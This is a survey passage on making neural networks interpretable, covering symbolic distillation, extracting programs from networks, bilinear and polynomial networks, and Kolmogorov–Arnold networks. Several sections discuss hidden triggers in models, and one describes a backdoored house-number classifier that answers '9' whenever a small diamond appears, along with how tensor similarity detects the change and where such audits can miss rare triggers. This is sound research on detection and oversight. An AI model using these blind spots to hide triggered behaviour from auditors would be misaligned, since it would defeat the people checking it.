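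Control looks more suitable because the controller of a simple machine may need only a few sensor readings, each with a clear meaning. Virgolin and Pissis list control among the fields where researchers have successfully applied symbolic regression.

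## Replacing parts of a trained network with formulas

Symbolic regression works poorly with hundreds of inputs, which neural networks handle easily. Some researchers therefore train a network first and look for formulas afterwards, a method called symbolic distillation. They run the network on data, record the inputs and outputs of one component, and search for a formula that reproduces the outputs from the inputs. They can then replace the component with the formula and run the rest of the network as before.

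Replacing parts of a trained network with formulas one at a time can make the search for those formulas much smaller. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an output of the form f(g(x₁) + … + g(x₁₀₀)), where finding either f or g alone would mean trying a billion formulas. Finding both at once would mean trying a billion billion combinations. If a network has already learned f and g as separate components, two searches of a billion formulas each are enough.

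### Recovering force laws

Cranmer and colleagues simulated small groups of particles that attract or repel one another and trained a graph network to predict each particle's acceleration. One component of the network takes a pair of particles and produces a list of numbers, called a message. The network adds up the messages that reach a particle, and a second component turns the total into an acceleration. Similarly, in Newton's mechanics, the forces on a particle add up and the total determines its acceleration.

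This layout alone didn't make the messages match the true forces. When each message had 100 numbers, the forces explained at most 4 percent of the variation in the main message components. When a message had only as many numbers as the simulated space had dimensions, two or three, the forces explained 95 percent or more. Accelerations add up, so the second component has to treat messages as adding up too. A message of 100 numbers can carry a lot besides the force, but one no longer than a force has no room for anything else, so it must be the force itself, possibly rotated and stretched.

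For gravity in three dimensions, the search returned

(0.021Δx − 0.077Δy) m₂ / r³,

where Δx and Δy are differences in position, r is the distance and m₂ is the mass of the other particle. This is the inverse-square law, but a reader has to know that the network mixes the axes. The receiving particle's own mass is missing because, as Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, explain, the messages can represent accelerations just as well as forces.

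The method also produced a new formula for the amount of matter around clumps of dark matter. To test it on unfamiliar cases, Cranmer and colleagues trained a network without the densest fifth of the clumps and extracted the formula again. The network's average error rose from 0.063 on the training data to 0.142 on the dense clumps, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089. The formula is therefore a better replacement for the network in unfamiliar cases, but it explains the network poorly there, because someone who used it to predict the network's behaviour would have missed the network's failure on dense clumps.

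A network can also predict well without containing a law to recover. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on planetary orbits, then trained it further to predict forces. Symbolic regression on its predictions found a different, incorrect law of gravity for each sample of data. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the problem to the transformer's design. The design divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the transformer had to learn which bins were neighbours. When they used continuous coordinates, added noise to the training inputs and gave the transformer only the most recent positions, it learned to represent forces. When given a longer history of positions, it fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done.

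In both successes, the designers knew what kind of law they wanted and built a network to suit it, but nobody knows how to design such a network for language.

### Formulas inside a language model

Tan and colleagues tried the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model with 28 feed-forward layers. They arbitrarily chose three of these layers, 7, 14 and 21, to replace. Each layer takes in 1,536 numbers, expands them to 8,960 and compresses them back to 1,536. That is far too many for a formula search, so they first cut the inputs to 32 numbers and the outputs to 8 using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data varies most and drops the rest. PySR then searched for one formula per output, 24 in all, which took seven to eight hours on an Apple laptop chip.

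They measured perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text. They also ran the original layers with the reduced inputs and outputs, to separate the effect of the formulas from that of the reduction. As another control, they bypassed each layer with an identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

| Layers 7, 14 and 21 | Perplexity | Rise in perplexity | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.62 | – | – |
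| Original, with reduced inputs and outputs | 13.73 | 3.11 | 0.257 |
| Formulas, with reduced inputs and outputs | 13.76 | 3.14 | 0.259 |
| Identity functions | 17.59 | 6.97 | 0.505 |

The formulas account for only 1 percent of the damage. Judged by perplexity alone, they copy what the cut left of the layers almost perfectly. But the cut removed 1,528 of the 1,536 output directions, and the formulas don't describe what the layers did in those directions. The cut keeps the directions that vary most, so it would tend to drop one that matters only in rare cases, such as a hidden trigger.

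The identity function is a weaker control than it looks because a transformer adds each feed-forward layer's output to the numbers it already holds. The identity function therefore adds another copy of the layer's input, which may do more harm than adding nothing. Always using the layer's average output would be a more informative control. If that also brought perplexity close to 13.76, the eight outputs and their formulas would hardly matter.

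The formulas are part of the model's computation, but they are not readable on their own. Tan and colleagues print none of the 24, and the variables have no names. Each of the 32 inputs is a weighted mixture of all 1,536 original numbers, and each of the 8 outputs is spread back over 1,536 numbers. Linking one layer's formulas to the rest of the model therefore takes 61,440 weights, far fewer than the roughly 41 million in the original layer. To understand the formulas, a reader would first need to know what the mixtures represent.

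The experiment was mainly about speed, and the altered model processed 8.3 percent more tokens per second. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this speedup may not compete with established methods, and that they tested the formulas only on the kind of text used to fit them. Replacing more layers would probably increase the loss much more. If each additional three layers added the same loss, replacing all 28 would raise perplexity to about 120.

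They also fitted formulas to a whole model's answers, where the variables do have names. When they asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to multiply two three-digit numbers, the selected formula was

x₁ (x₀ + 1/(1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀)).

The correct formula, x₀x₁, was also among the candidates. Tan and colleagues take such extra terms as signs of systematic errors. The extra term is usually tiny, but it makes the answer too large by about 3.6 times x₁ when x₀ is 465, and too small by about the same amount when x₀ is 509. An auditor could test this by having the model multiply by these two numbers. If the errors didn't appear, the sine term would be an accident of the fit.

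### Networks too irregular for short formulas

Distillation often fails even on small tables of data with named inputs. Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026) argue in *Teaching the Teacher* that this happens because networks learn functions with too many sharp rises and falls for a short formula to follow. On a standard data set of Californian house prices, an ordinary network explained 77 percent of the variation, while a formula fitted directly to the data explained 43 percent. The network's output was also far more sensitive to small changes in its inputs, with an average slope of 35, compared with 0.6 for the formula.

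Their remedy is to make the network smoother during training, before anyone looks for a formula. One version minimises

loss + λ × (average squared slope at the training points),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope here combines the output's sensitivity to every input, and its technical name is the Jacobian norm. The other version, the Lipschitz penalty, limits how much each table of weights can stretch its input, which restrains the network everywhere, including far from the data.

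Dhar and colleagues compared formulas distilled from smoothed and ordinary networks on 20 data sets, with 50 trials on each. Smoothing with a slope penalty raised the share of variation the formulas explained by an average of 5.3 percentage points, and smoothing with a Lipschitz penalty raised it by 3.6. The formulas improved on every data set, but three of them accounted for more than half of the slope penalty's total gain, and its median gain was about 3 points. After smoothing, the formulas still explained only about 41 percent of the variation on average. This low share may partly reflect a weak search for formulas, which ran for ten generations and used only the four basic arithmetic operations.

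Smoothing also makes the network less accurate. With one setting on the house-price data, it cut the average slope from 35 to 0.4 and the share of variation explained from 77 to 56 percent. That loss may be acceptable to someone who wants a formula to replace the network, but smoothing doesn't help someone who has to explain a network already in use, because the formula would describe a different, smoother network.

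### A proposal to turn networks into checkable code

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes converting whole AI systems into ordinary code. AI would train networks to discover useful algorithms, then rewrite those algorithms as code, with a mathematical proof that the code meets a specification. People would write the specification with AI's help, and secure hardware would run only code with a valid proof.

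They argue that this need not make AI less capable. Networks learn well because a computer can improve their weights in small steps, which it can't do with a Python program. They say this advantage no longer matters once training is over.

A proof that a program meets its specification would also let people read the specification instead of the code. They wouldn't have to trust the AI that wrote the code, because they could check the proof. A proof may be very hard to find, but checking one is simple, and a checker for the proof language Metamath takes only 300 lines of Python. A program of a million lines would be acceptable if its specification was short and clear and the proof was valid.

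This approach depends heavily on the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro start with requirements that are easy to specify, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They set aside harder ones, such as "don't drive humanity extinct". Many oversight tasks involve the harder kind. For example, no one can prove that a filter catches all harmful requests without first defining "harmful" precisely.

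*On Controllability of AI* collected objections to provably safe AI in 2020, three years before the proposal. In it, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel points out that a proof about a machine in the real world depends on current physics, and may become irrelevant when physics is revised. Another researcher suspects that nobody can prove anything important about an extremely complex system. Tegmark and Omohundro would handle complexity by dividing programs into small pieces and proving each one separately. As they expected, AI has since become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check. But such proofs require code to prove things about, and Tegmark and Omohundro concede that the workings of language models look "far too messy" for easy verification. They also worry that only an AI with human-level general intelligence could turn all its own knowledge into code, which might be too late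 for safety. They propose instead that a second AI study the first one's network and extract the code.

### From networks to programs

Tegmark also worked on an early attempt at extraction. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) built MIPS, which turns small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, into Python code.

1. Find the smallest network that performs the task perfectly.
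2. Simplify its weights without changing its behaviour.
3. Group its internal states into clusters and label each cluster with whole numbers or bits.
4. List how the states change with each input, and search for formulas that reproduce the list.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 simple tasks, such as adding binary numbers or tracking a running total. The language model GPT-4 Turbo solved 30, but failed on 13 that MIPS solved. The researchers left out any task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, and today's language models are far stronger than GPT-4 Turbo. MIPS failed when a network stored information as continuous quantities, as the network for finding the most common number in a list did. It also failed when noise put a few wrong entries in the list of states.

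For binary addition, MIPS produced a short program that carries a bit from one column to the next, as people do on paper. The researchers then wrote a proof by hand in Dafny, a verification tool, that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. This is a small example of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, on a task with an obvious specification.

Code can still be hard to read. When the task was to sum the last five numbers, MIPS without its simplification step produced a program with lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With that step, the program stored the last five numbers and added them.

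Larger networks make this problem much worse. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translated small transformers into a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a text, the full translation had 16,201,616 lines. The researchers then removed everything that made little difference to the model's answers, which left three lines that count the characters and choose the most common one.

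Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. When a model still worked on the longer inputs, they found a short program for all eight algorithmic tasks and for 9 of 14 artificial languages. They never found one for a model that failed on the longer inputs. This is a problem for overseers, because the models that fail on unfamiliar inputs are the ones that most need explaining, though a failed translation could serve as a warning. Even a successful translation may miss some of the model's behavior, because a program passed if it matched the model on 90 percent of inputs. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, though parts of it might.

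In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) looked for such parts in real language models. They studied attention heads, which move information between token positions. For each head, they gave a language model examples of which tokens the head drew on, and the model wrote a Python program to predict that pattern from the text alone. The programs refer to words, positions and grammar, so their variables have names, unlike those in the Qwen experiment. Writing programs for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150.

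Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs, starting with those the programs matched best, raised perplexity by as little as 16 percent. Hayes and colleagues also tried switching the same heads off. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs raised perplexity less than switching the heads off did, whatever share of the heads they replaced. In TinyLlama, there was no difference until they had replaced about a quarter of the heads, so the programs for those heads may be accurate even though the heads hardly affect the model's predictions.

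The best program for a head had been written for a different head in 96 percent of cases for GPT-2 and 99.9 percent for TinyLlama. Many heads attend mostly to the first token of the text, so one simple program can fit a lot of them. The programs still describe other heads poorly. Each program replaces only a head's attention pattern. The weights that determine what information the head moves stay in place, as do all the feed-forward layers.

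## Polynomial networks

A polynomial of degree d in n inputs has C(n + d, d) terms, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a.

| Inputs | Terms at degree 2 | Terms at degree 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 286 |
| 100 | 5,151 | 176,851 |
| 1,000 | 501,501 | 167,668,501 |

GMDH stacks small polynomials to avoid fitting all these terms, but its model of the British economy could still have 10¹⁵ terms when multiplied out. Modern polynomial networks also stack polynomials, but gradient descent trains all their layers together, so they can learn functions that GMDH misses.

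### Keeping few terms, or few factors

One way to keep a polynomial small is to make it sparse by setting most coefficients to zero. Each remaining term still shows which inputs it uses and has its own coefficient, so a reader can read the terms one at a time. However, as in GMDH, this is likely to remove a term that matters only in rare cases.

The alternative, low rank, keeps every term but computes all the coefficients from a few weighted sums. At degree 2 the model is

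P(x) = b + u₀·x + λ₁(u₁·x)² + … + λᵣ(uᵣ·x)²,

where u·x means multiplying each input by its weight in u and adding up the results. With 1,000 inputs and ten squares, 10,010 numbers determine all 500,500 second-degree coefficients. But no pair of inputs has a number of its own any more. To find out how x₃ and x₇ interact, a reader has to add up contributions from all ten squares, each of which mixes all 1,000 inputs. From degree 3 upwards, it is also hard to find the factors of a given polynomial. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, note that computing the smallest possible number of factors is NP-hard, and that a best approximation with a given number may not exist.

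Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022), in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, used low-rank polynomials as readable classifiers. One task was sorting messages from online discussion groups by the group they came from. With 146,016 inputs, which form more than 10 billion pairs, their degree-2 model was right 84.7 percent of the time and a deep network 84.9 percent. On a data set about forest cover with only 54 inputs, the degree-2 model was right 77 percent of the time and the deep network 97 percent. They needed cubic terms and eight learned curves per input to close most of that gap.

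Their model was also slightly better than the deep network at telling apart 200 bird species in photographs. But an ordinary neural network had first turned each photograph into 278 named attributes, such as beak shape, so the readable model's inputs came from an opaque one. Dubey and colleagues also tried sparsity on this task and found that 6 percent of the possible pairs of attributes, which is still about 2,300 pairs, were enough for competitive accuracy.

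They then tested the explanations on people. Participants studied eight bird photographs, each with the seven terms that had contributed most to the model's prediction. Then they saw only the terms for five new photographs and guessed which of two species the model had chosen. They were right 71 percent of the time with the polynomial, 67 percent with a linear model, and 65 percent with LIME, which approximates a deep network near one input by a linear model. Guessing would give 50 percent. The researchers excluded everyone who got the first question wrong and scored the rest on the other four questions.

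With both the polynomial and LIME, people did best with seven terms and did worse with longer explanations. So the study supports using short extracts from a polynomial, which is weaker than showing that people can read the whole polynomial.

### The bilinear layer

Researchers have since put polynomials inside deep networks, mostly by means of the bilinear layer. It computes

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx),

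where ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element. Each unit multiplies two weighted sums of the inputs. If w and v are the weights of unit a, its output is

(w·x)(v·x) = Σ wᵢvⱼxᵢxⱼ, summed over all pairs i, j.

The numbers wᵢvⱼ for all the units form a third-order tensor, a three-way table with one entry for each unit and each pair of inputs. This table describes the layer completely. An ordinary MLP has no such table because its fixed curve produces interactions among any number of inputs.

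A three-way table is hard to read, so an analyst first fixes one output direction, such as the combination of units that the network uses to score the digit 3. Adding up the units' tables in those proportions leaves a square matrix whose entry in row i and column j multiplies xᵢxⱼ. Since xᵢxⱼ equals xⱼxᵢ, the analyst can replace the two matching entries by their average, which makes the matrix symmetric. Every symmetric matrix splits into perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, each with a number called its eigenvalue. In terms of these,

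output = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

where each v is now an eigenvector of length 1 and λ is its eigenvalue. No eigenvector interacts with any other, so a reader can consider each square separately.

Take a layer with two inputs and the single unit (2x₁ + x₂)(x₁ + 2x₂), which multiplies out to 2x₁² + 5x₁x₂ + 2x₂². Its symmetric matrix has 2 in both diagonal places and 2.5 in the other two. The eigenvalues are 4.5 and −0.5, and the output is

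4.5 × (x₁ + x₂)²/2 − 0.5 × (x₁ − x₂)²/2.

The unit responds mainly to the absolute value of the inputs' sum, and a difference between the inputs lowers the output slightly. A reader might drop the small second term, which gives 36 instead of 35 for inputs of 3 and 1, and 0 instead of −1 for inputs of 1 and −1. The error is small in both cases, but in the second the output is no longer negative.

For every possible input, the size of the error can't exceed the largest absolute value among the dropped eigenvalues times the sum of the squared inputs. For the inputs 1 and −1, this limit is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is exactly the error that occurs. Testing alone can't establish a limit for every input, because it covers only the inputs tried.

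### Eigenvectors in image and language models

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Pearce, Dooms and colleagues trained small networks with one bilinear layer to recognise handwritten digits. Because the inputs were pixels, the researchers could draw each eigenvector as a picture. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for the digit 5 were sizeable. The two most important positive eigenvectors detected the stroke at the top of the 5, in slightly different positions, and the next two detected the bottom. The leading eigenvectors were also much the same in every training run, unlike the formulas that PySR finds in noisy data.

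*Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier paper by three of the researchers, found that ten eigenvectors per digit were enough to keep the loss of accuracy below 1 percent. The whole classifier is then about 100 pictures. But looking at them one at a time can mislead a reader. For example, the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 responded most strongly to images of 4s. The network apparently works despite this because a negative eigenvector detects the horizontal line in the middle of a 4 and cancels the response.

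Pearce and colleagues also found a weakness by reading the pictures. In networks trained without added noise, some eigenvectors put large weights on pixels at the edge of the image, which are almost never lit in the training data. Working only from the weights, without running the network, they designed an edge pattern that made it misread digits. This is good evidence for the premise that readers can predict failures, though for a very small model.

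Language is harder because the output directions have no obvious meaning. Pearce and colleagues took these directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few recurring directions, or features. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, they found a feature that reverses the expected mood after a word like "not". If the text so far makes "bad" likely and the current word is "not", the feature makes words like "good" more likely. The feature's matrix had one large positive and one large negative eigenvalue, and its biggest interactions worked like an AND gate, requiring both a negation and a negative mood.

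The researchers say they cherry-picked this example. When the feature was active, its two main eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with its true activity, leaving more than half of the variation unexplained. Across three language models of up to 16 layers, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features. That leaves as much as 44 percent of the variation unexplained, and the match was generally worse when the feature was inactive. An overseer might care about those cases because a harmful feature that should be inactive may turn on weakly.

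### Networks that only add and multiply

Some researchers go further and make every layer a polynomial. *Multilinear Operator Networks* (2024) introduced MONet, an image classifier made entirely of linear and multilinear operations, but left open which polynomials MONet can express. Wang, Gregory and Chrysos later introduced PolyNeXt in *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026). On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object, a PolyNeXt model with 26 million parameters scored 83.9 percent. A comparable standard network scored 83.0, and a somewhat larger MONet scored 81.3.

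That PolyNeXt model still rescales its numbers in each layer, which requires division and square roots. A version restricted to additions and multiplications scored 82.7 percent. Wang and colleagues wanted accuracy and a network that could eventually run on encrypted data, and they didn't try to read it. Their designs have up to 200 layers. If each layer doubled the degree, a 200-layer network would be a polynomial of degree 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, so a network can be a polynomial and still be unreadable.

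A transformer also needs polynomial attention. Standard attention gives each earlier token a score, applies an exponential function to the scores, and divides the results by their total so that the weights add up to 1. Bilinear attention computes two scores for each pair of tokens and multiplies them. Each score is a product of two quantities that depend on the text, and the layer multiplies these four quantities by a fifth, the information that attention moves, so it has degree 5. The weights can be negative and no longer add up to 1.

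Bilinear feed-forward layers perform almost as well as standard ones. Pearce and colleagues found that they reach the same loss with equal training time and do marginally worse with equal data. An independent researcher also tested bilinear attention, training four language models of about 500 million parameters until their loss reached 3.0, a perplexity of 20. Bilinear feed-forward layers made almost no difference, and a model with both changes needed about 4 percent more data. But bilinear attention added about 10 percent more parameters, and a few normalising steps were still not polynomials. Smaller polynomial models did much worse, possibly because the training settings suited standard attention. The researcher estimates that polynomial models could be anywhere from 15 percent worse to 10 percent better than standard ones. Leading language models are hundreds of times larger, and these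 tests don't show how the changes would affect performance at that scale.

*Reading Why* (2026) gives direct evidence that a polynomial network can be easier to explain. It studies a text classifier that is a polynomial as long as the totals that normalise its attention are held fixed. An established method divides the classifier's score among the words by adding up the score's slope along a path from a baseline input to the real one. For a polynomial, a computer can do this sum exactly, so the words' shares add up to the score. Replacing the bilinear feed-forward layer with one that used a standard curve only lowered accuracy from 79 to 77 percent. But the shares no longer added up to the score, and their agreement with the words that human annotators had marked fell from 0.53 to 0.46. The word ranked as most important changed the answer in 27 percent of test pairs, compared with 45 percent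 for the polynomial.

### Comparing networks without multiplying out

The number of polynomial terms grows very quickly as bilinear layers are stacked. Five layers give a polynomial of degree 32. With 384 inputs, as in the small language models of Alves and Vicente, it could have about 7 × 10⁴⁷ terms. The number of eigenvectors also grows quickly. In a two-layer network with 300 numbers per layer, the second layer has up to 300 eigenvectors for each output. Each of these is an output direction for the first layer, with up to 300 eigenvectors of its own, which gives up to 90,000 per output. A third layer would raise this to 27 million. Pearce and colleagues concede that this method alone is unlikely to be useful for realistic language models.

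Defenders of these networks reply that nobody needs to multiply the layers out. The product (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) … (1 + x₂₀) has more than a million terms. One way to compare it with the same product ending in (1 − x₂₀) is to multiply the matching coefficients of the two polynomials and add up the results. Doing this one factor at a time takes 20 small calculations instead of more than a million. The first 19 factors each contribute 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, and the last contributes 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. The total is 2¹⁹ × 0 = 0, so the two polynomials have zero similarity by this measure.

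Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, apply this idea to whole networks. Their program compares the units in the two networks' first layers, uses the results to compare the second layers, and continues layer by layer to the output. The result, called tensor similarity, lies between −1 and 1. It equals the similarity of the two networks' outputs, averaged over all normally distributed random inputs, but the program computes it from the weights alone. A similarity of exactly 1 means that the networks compute the same function, up to a positive scaling factor, even if their weights look different.

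The researchers tested it on a hidden trigger. A one-layer network learned to read house numbers, and then learned to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. The trigger worked 96 percent of the time, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 81 percent. The researchers compared snapshots of the network from before and after it learned the trigger. The score below measures how much more alike two snapshots from the same period looked than two from different periods.

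| What the researchers compared | Score |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights, one by one | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole network | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs works best if the tester already knows about the diamond. Tensor similarity doesn't require that knowledge, and it identifies the digit that changed. But it requires a trusted earlier snapshot, and it doesn't reveal the diamond. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are better at detecting a change than at finding the components that cause it. They also ran the method on a two-layer, attention-only language model, where it separated stages of training that other measures didn't clearly separate.

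A similarity close to 1 guarantees much less than a similarity of exactly 1. In the two-input example, the full function and the version without its small term have a tensor similarity of 0.994, yet when the first input is 1 and the second is −1, one gives −1 and the other gives 0. Such a difference rarely matters on random inputs. A trigger that affects very few inputs could also lower the similarity too little for anyone to notice.

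### Polynomials as a lens on ordinary networks

All this requires a network built from polynomials, and today's leading language models aren't built that way. A bilinear autoencoder works on an ordinary network by using polynomials to describe its internal activity. Each of the autoencoder's features is a weighted sum of squares, like the output of a bilinear layer, so researchers can study its shape through its eigenvectors. A single square is large outside a flat slab. Adding two squares gives an ellipsoid, and subtracting one from another gives a hyperboloid, which can represent "this but not that".

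The autoencoder learns to reconstruct the products of all pairs of numbers in the network's activity. With 1,536 numbers there are 2.4 million products, but *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) shows how to compute the reconstruction error without computing each product. In one hand-picked example from that paper, a feature arranges the first digits of years in a circle. In another, from *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026), a feature found in the language model Qwen 3.5 is positive for the "for" in "for example" and "for instance" and negative for "for" elsewhere.

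The description leaves out the activity's overall sign, because reversing the sign of every number in the activity doesn't change the products. If the network treats the two cases differently, the autoencoder can't show it. Dooms and colleagues also found that autoencoders with different built-in assumptions recover the same overall region of the network's activity but divide it into different features. As with models that predict equally well, a reader's account of the network then depends on which autoencoder they trained.

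### Exact analysis and reading

An overseer could use tensor similarity to establish that two networks compute the same function without knowing what that function does. Exact analysis requires only the right algebra, but to understand a network, a reader also needs few enough parts, names for the directions, and a way to tell which parts matter.

Even a tiny model can lack the last of these. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on how transformers work, Anthropic researchers (2026) split a one-layer transformer's prediction of the word "acetylcholine" into exact contributions from three paths through the model. But they couldn't tell which weights were useful and which were noise that training had not removed.

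The weights are easier to read when the reader knows what to look for. *Ambitious Mech Interp w/ Tensor-transformers on toy languages*, a project proposal, trains a polynomial transformer on an invented language with simple rules. In this language "alice" is followed by "sees" 70 percent of the time, "helps" 20 percent and "finds" 10 percent, and these probabilities can be read directly from the weights. Four other rules link words that are further apart, such as "beach … big" followed by "at". Two of these rules show up clearly in the attention weights. The other two appear there as negative numbers, which seem to mean the opposite until the reader multiplies them by another negative number elsewhere in the model.

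## Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

The units of a polynomial network multiply their inputs. The units of a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) can only add, so curves of one variable have to do everything else. That is enough even for multiplication:

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

The product xy equals (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, which for 3 and 5 gives 16 − 1 = 15. Computing it this way takes two sums, x + y and x − y, each passed through a quadratic function. For positive numbers, one sum is enough, because xy = exp(log x + log y).

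### The theorem and the dispute over its use

In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert asked whether nesting continuous functions of at most two variables could produce every continuous function of three, and conjectured that it couldn't. As Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Vladimir Arnold proved in 1957 that it could. Later that year Andrey Kolmogorov showed that addition and functions of one variable are enough, for any number of inputs. If f is a continuous function of n inputs between 0 and 1, the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem says that

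f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ Φ_q(φ_q1(x₁) + … + φ_qn(xₙ)), summed over q = 1, …, 2n + 1.

Each inner curve φ takes one input, and each outer curve Φ takes one sum. A function of two inputs needs ten inner curves and five outer ones.

The theorem uses the same ten inner curves for every continuous function of two inputs and changes only the outer curves, whereas the logarithms in the multiplication example suit multiplication in particular. The five sums encode the position of the point (x₁, x₂), and the outer curves turn this code into the right output.

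Curves that can do this are very rough, and Liu and colleagues note that they can be fractal, with detail at every scale. In 1989 Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio declared the theorem irrelevant to neural networks because a network could hardly learn such curves from data. Věra Kůrková replied in 1991 that a network only has to approximate a function, and that approximations of the rough curves are enough for this.

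Kůrková's reply is about what a network can compute, and it doesn't make the network much easier to read. A close approximation of a fractal curve is still jagged, and the inner curves are the same for every function, so a reader can't learn anything about a particular function from them.

Liu and colleagues revived the idea with a different argument. Most functions in science and daily life, they suggest, are smooth and consist of a few simple steps, so smooth curves may be enough if the network can have more layers than the theorem's two. Their example is

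exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²)).

Three layers of smooth curves can compute this exactly, one for the squares, one for the sines and one for the exponential, but two layers may not be enough if the curves must be smooth. Liu and colleagues knew of no theorem that covers the deeper networks. Noorizadegan and colleagues describe KANs as inspired by the theorem "rather than dictated" by it. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that a small KAN with readable curves exists for any particular task.

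### A layer of curves

A KAN layer has one curve for each pair of an input and an output, and each output is a plain sum:

y_j = φ_j1(x₁) + φ_j2(x₂) + … + φ_jn(xₙ).

A layer with two inputs and five outputs has ten curves. A second layer that turns the five outputs into one adds five more. This network has the theorem's shape for two inputs, which Liu and colleagues write as [2, 5, 1]. Their overfitted network of 15 curves had this shape. Designers can stack as many layers as they like, as in an MLP.

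Each curve has the form

φ(x) = w₁ · x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) + w₂ · (c₁B₁(x) + c₂B₂(x) + …).

The first term is a fixed, gently bending curve. The B's are B-splines, which are smooth bumps placed side by side along the x-axis, and training sets the height c of each. The grid size is the number of intervals on the axis. Liu and colleagues usually make the bumps from cubic pieces, so a grid of five intervals has eight bumps, and changing one bump's height affects the curve only over the nearest four intervals. To add detail, they switch to a finer grid and fit the new bumps to the old curve by least squares, which avoids retraining the network from scratch.

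The grid covers a limited range, which the program shifts during training to follow the input values. Well outside this range, all the bumps are zero and only the first term remains. A plot of the curve over the grid therefore doesn't show what the network does with inputs far from its training data. Someone who knows the formula can work this out, but they would have to think to check.

### From a network to a formula

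Liu and colleagues demonstrate the whole procedure on data from exp(sin(πx) + y²).

1. Train a [2, 5, 1] network with a penalty on the size of its curves, measured as each curve's average absolute output over the data. A second penalty, on entropy, discourages the network from spreading its work evenly over many curves. After training, four of the five middle units do almost nothing.
2. Prune the network. A unit stays only if its largest incoming curve and its largest outgoing curve both have a size above 0.01. Here one unit survives, with three curves.
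3. Name the curves. They look like a sine, a parabola and an exponential. The user can enter these names or ask the program for suggestions, and the program then fits each curve with c · f(ax + b) + d, where f is the named function.
4. Train the remaining constants. The error falls to the limit of the computer's precision, which indicates that the names are right.
5. Write out the formula. The program prints 1.0 exp(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)).

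Unlike ordinary symbolic regression, a Kolmogorov–Arnold network gives the user curves to inspect before the formula is finished. If no known function matches a curve, the user can still plot it. Liu and colleagues give the example of a Bessel function, a wavy curve from physics that a formula search can't find unless the user lists it in advance as a candidate.

Pruning can delete a unit that matters only in rare cases, because a curve's size is an average. *KAN 2.0* (2024) makes a different criticism of the measure, that it uses only local information about each connection, and proposes another score.

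Even a very small KAN can be hard to understand. When Liu and colleagues trained one to multiply x and y, it used the identity 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²), which few people would recognise from the plots. *KAN 2.0* therefore adds units that multiply. The network doesn't need them, according to the theorem, but with them it computes xy in one unit and all its plots are straight lines.

Another network learned the formula for adding velocities in relativity, (u + v)/(1 + uv). Liu and colleagues had needed five layers to build this by hand, but the trained network needed only two. In hindsight they could explain why:

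(u + v)/(1 + uv) = tanh(artanh u + artanh v).

Physicists call artanh u the rapidity, and rapidities simply add. A physicist might learn something from such a network, but other readers would see three unfamiliar curves. Liu and colleagues themselves warn that fitting a computation into such a small network can make it harder to interpret.

In a harder test, they looked for a formula that predicts the signature of a knot, a whole number that mathematicians use to tell knots apart, from three geometric quantities, λ, μᵣ and μᵢ. Mathematicians working with Google DeepMind had already found a short expression, λμᵣ/(μᵣ² + μᵢ²), which gives the right signature 83.1 percent of the time. A KAN with only eight curves produced a formula that was right 84.0 percent of the time, but it was a nest of exponentials, sines and tangents with about two dozen constants. Every curve had a name, and the whole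 was still unreadable. Only after the researchers assumed that the answer was a ratio of polynomials did they get something similar to the mathematicians' formula:

4.76λμᵣ / (3.09μᵢ + 6.05μᵣ² + 3.54μᵢ²).

This is evidence against the premise that a whole made of readable parts is readable, and it comes from a network with eight parts.

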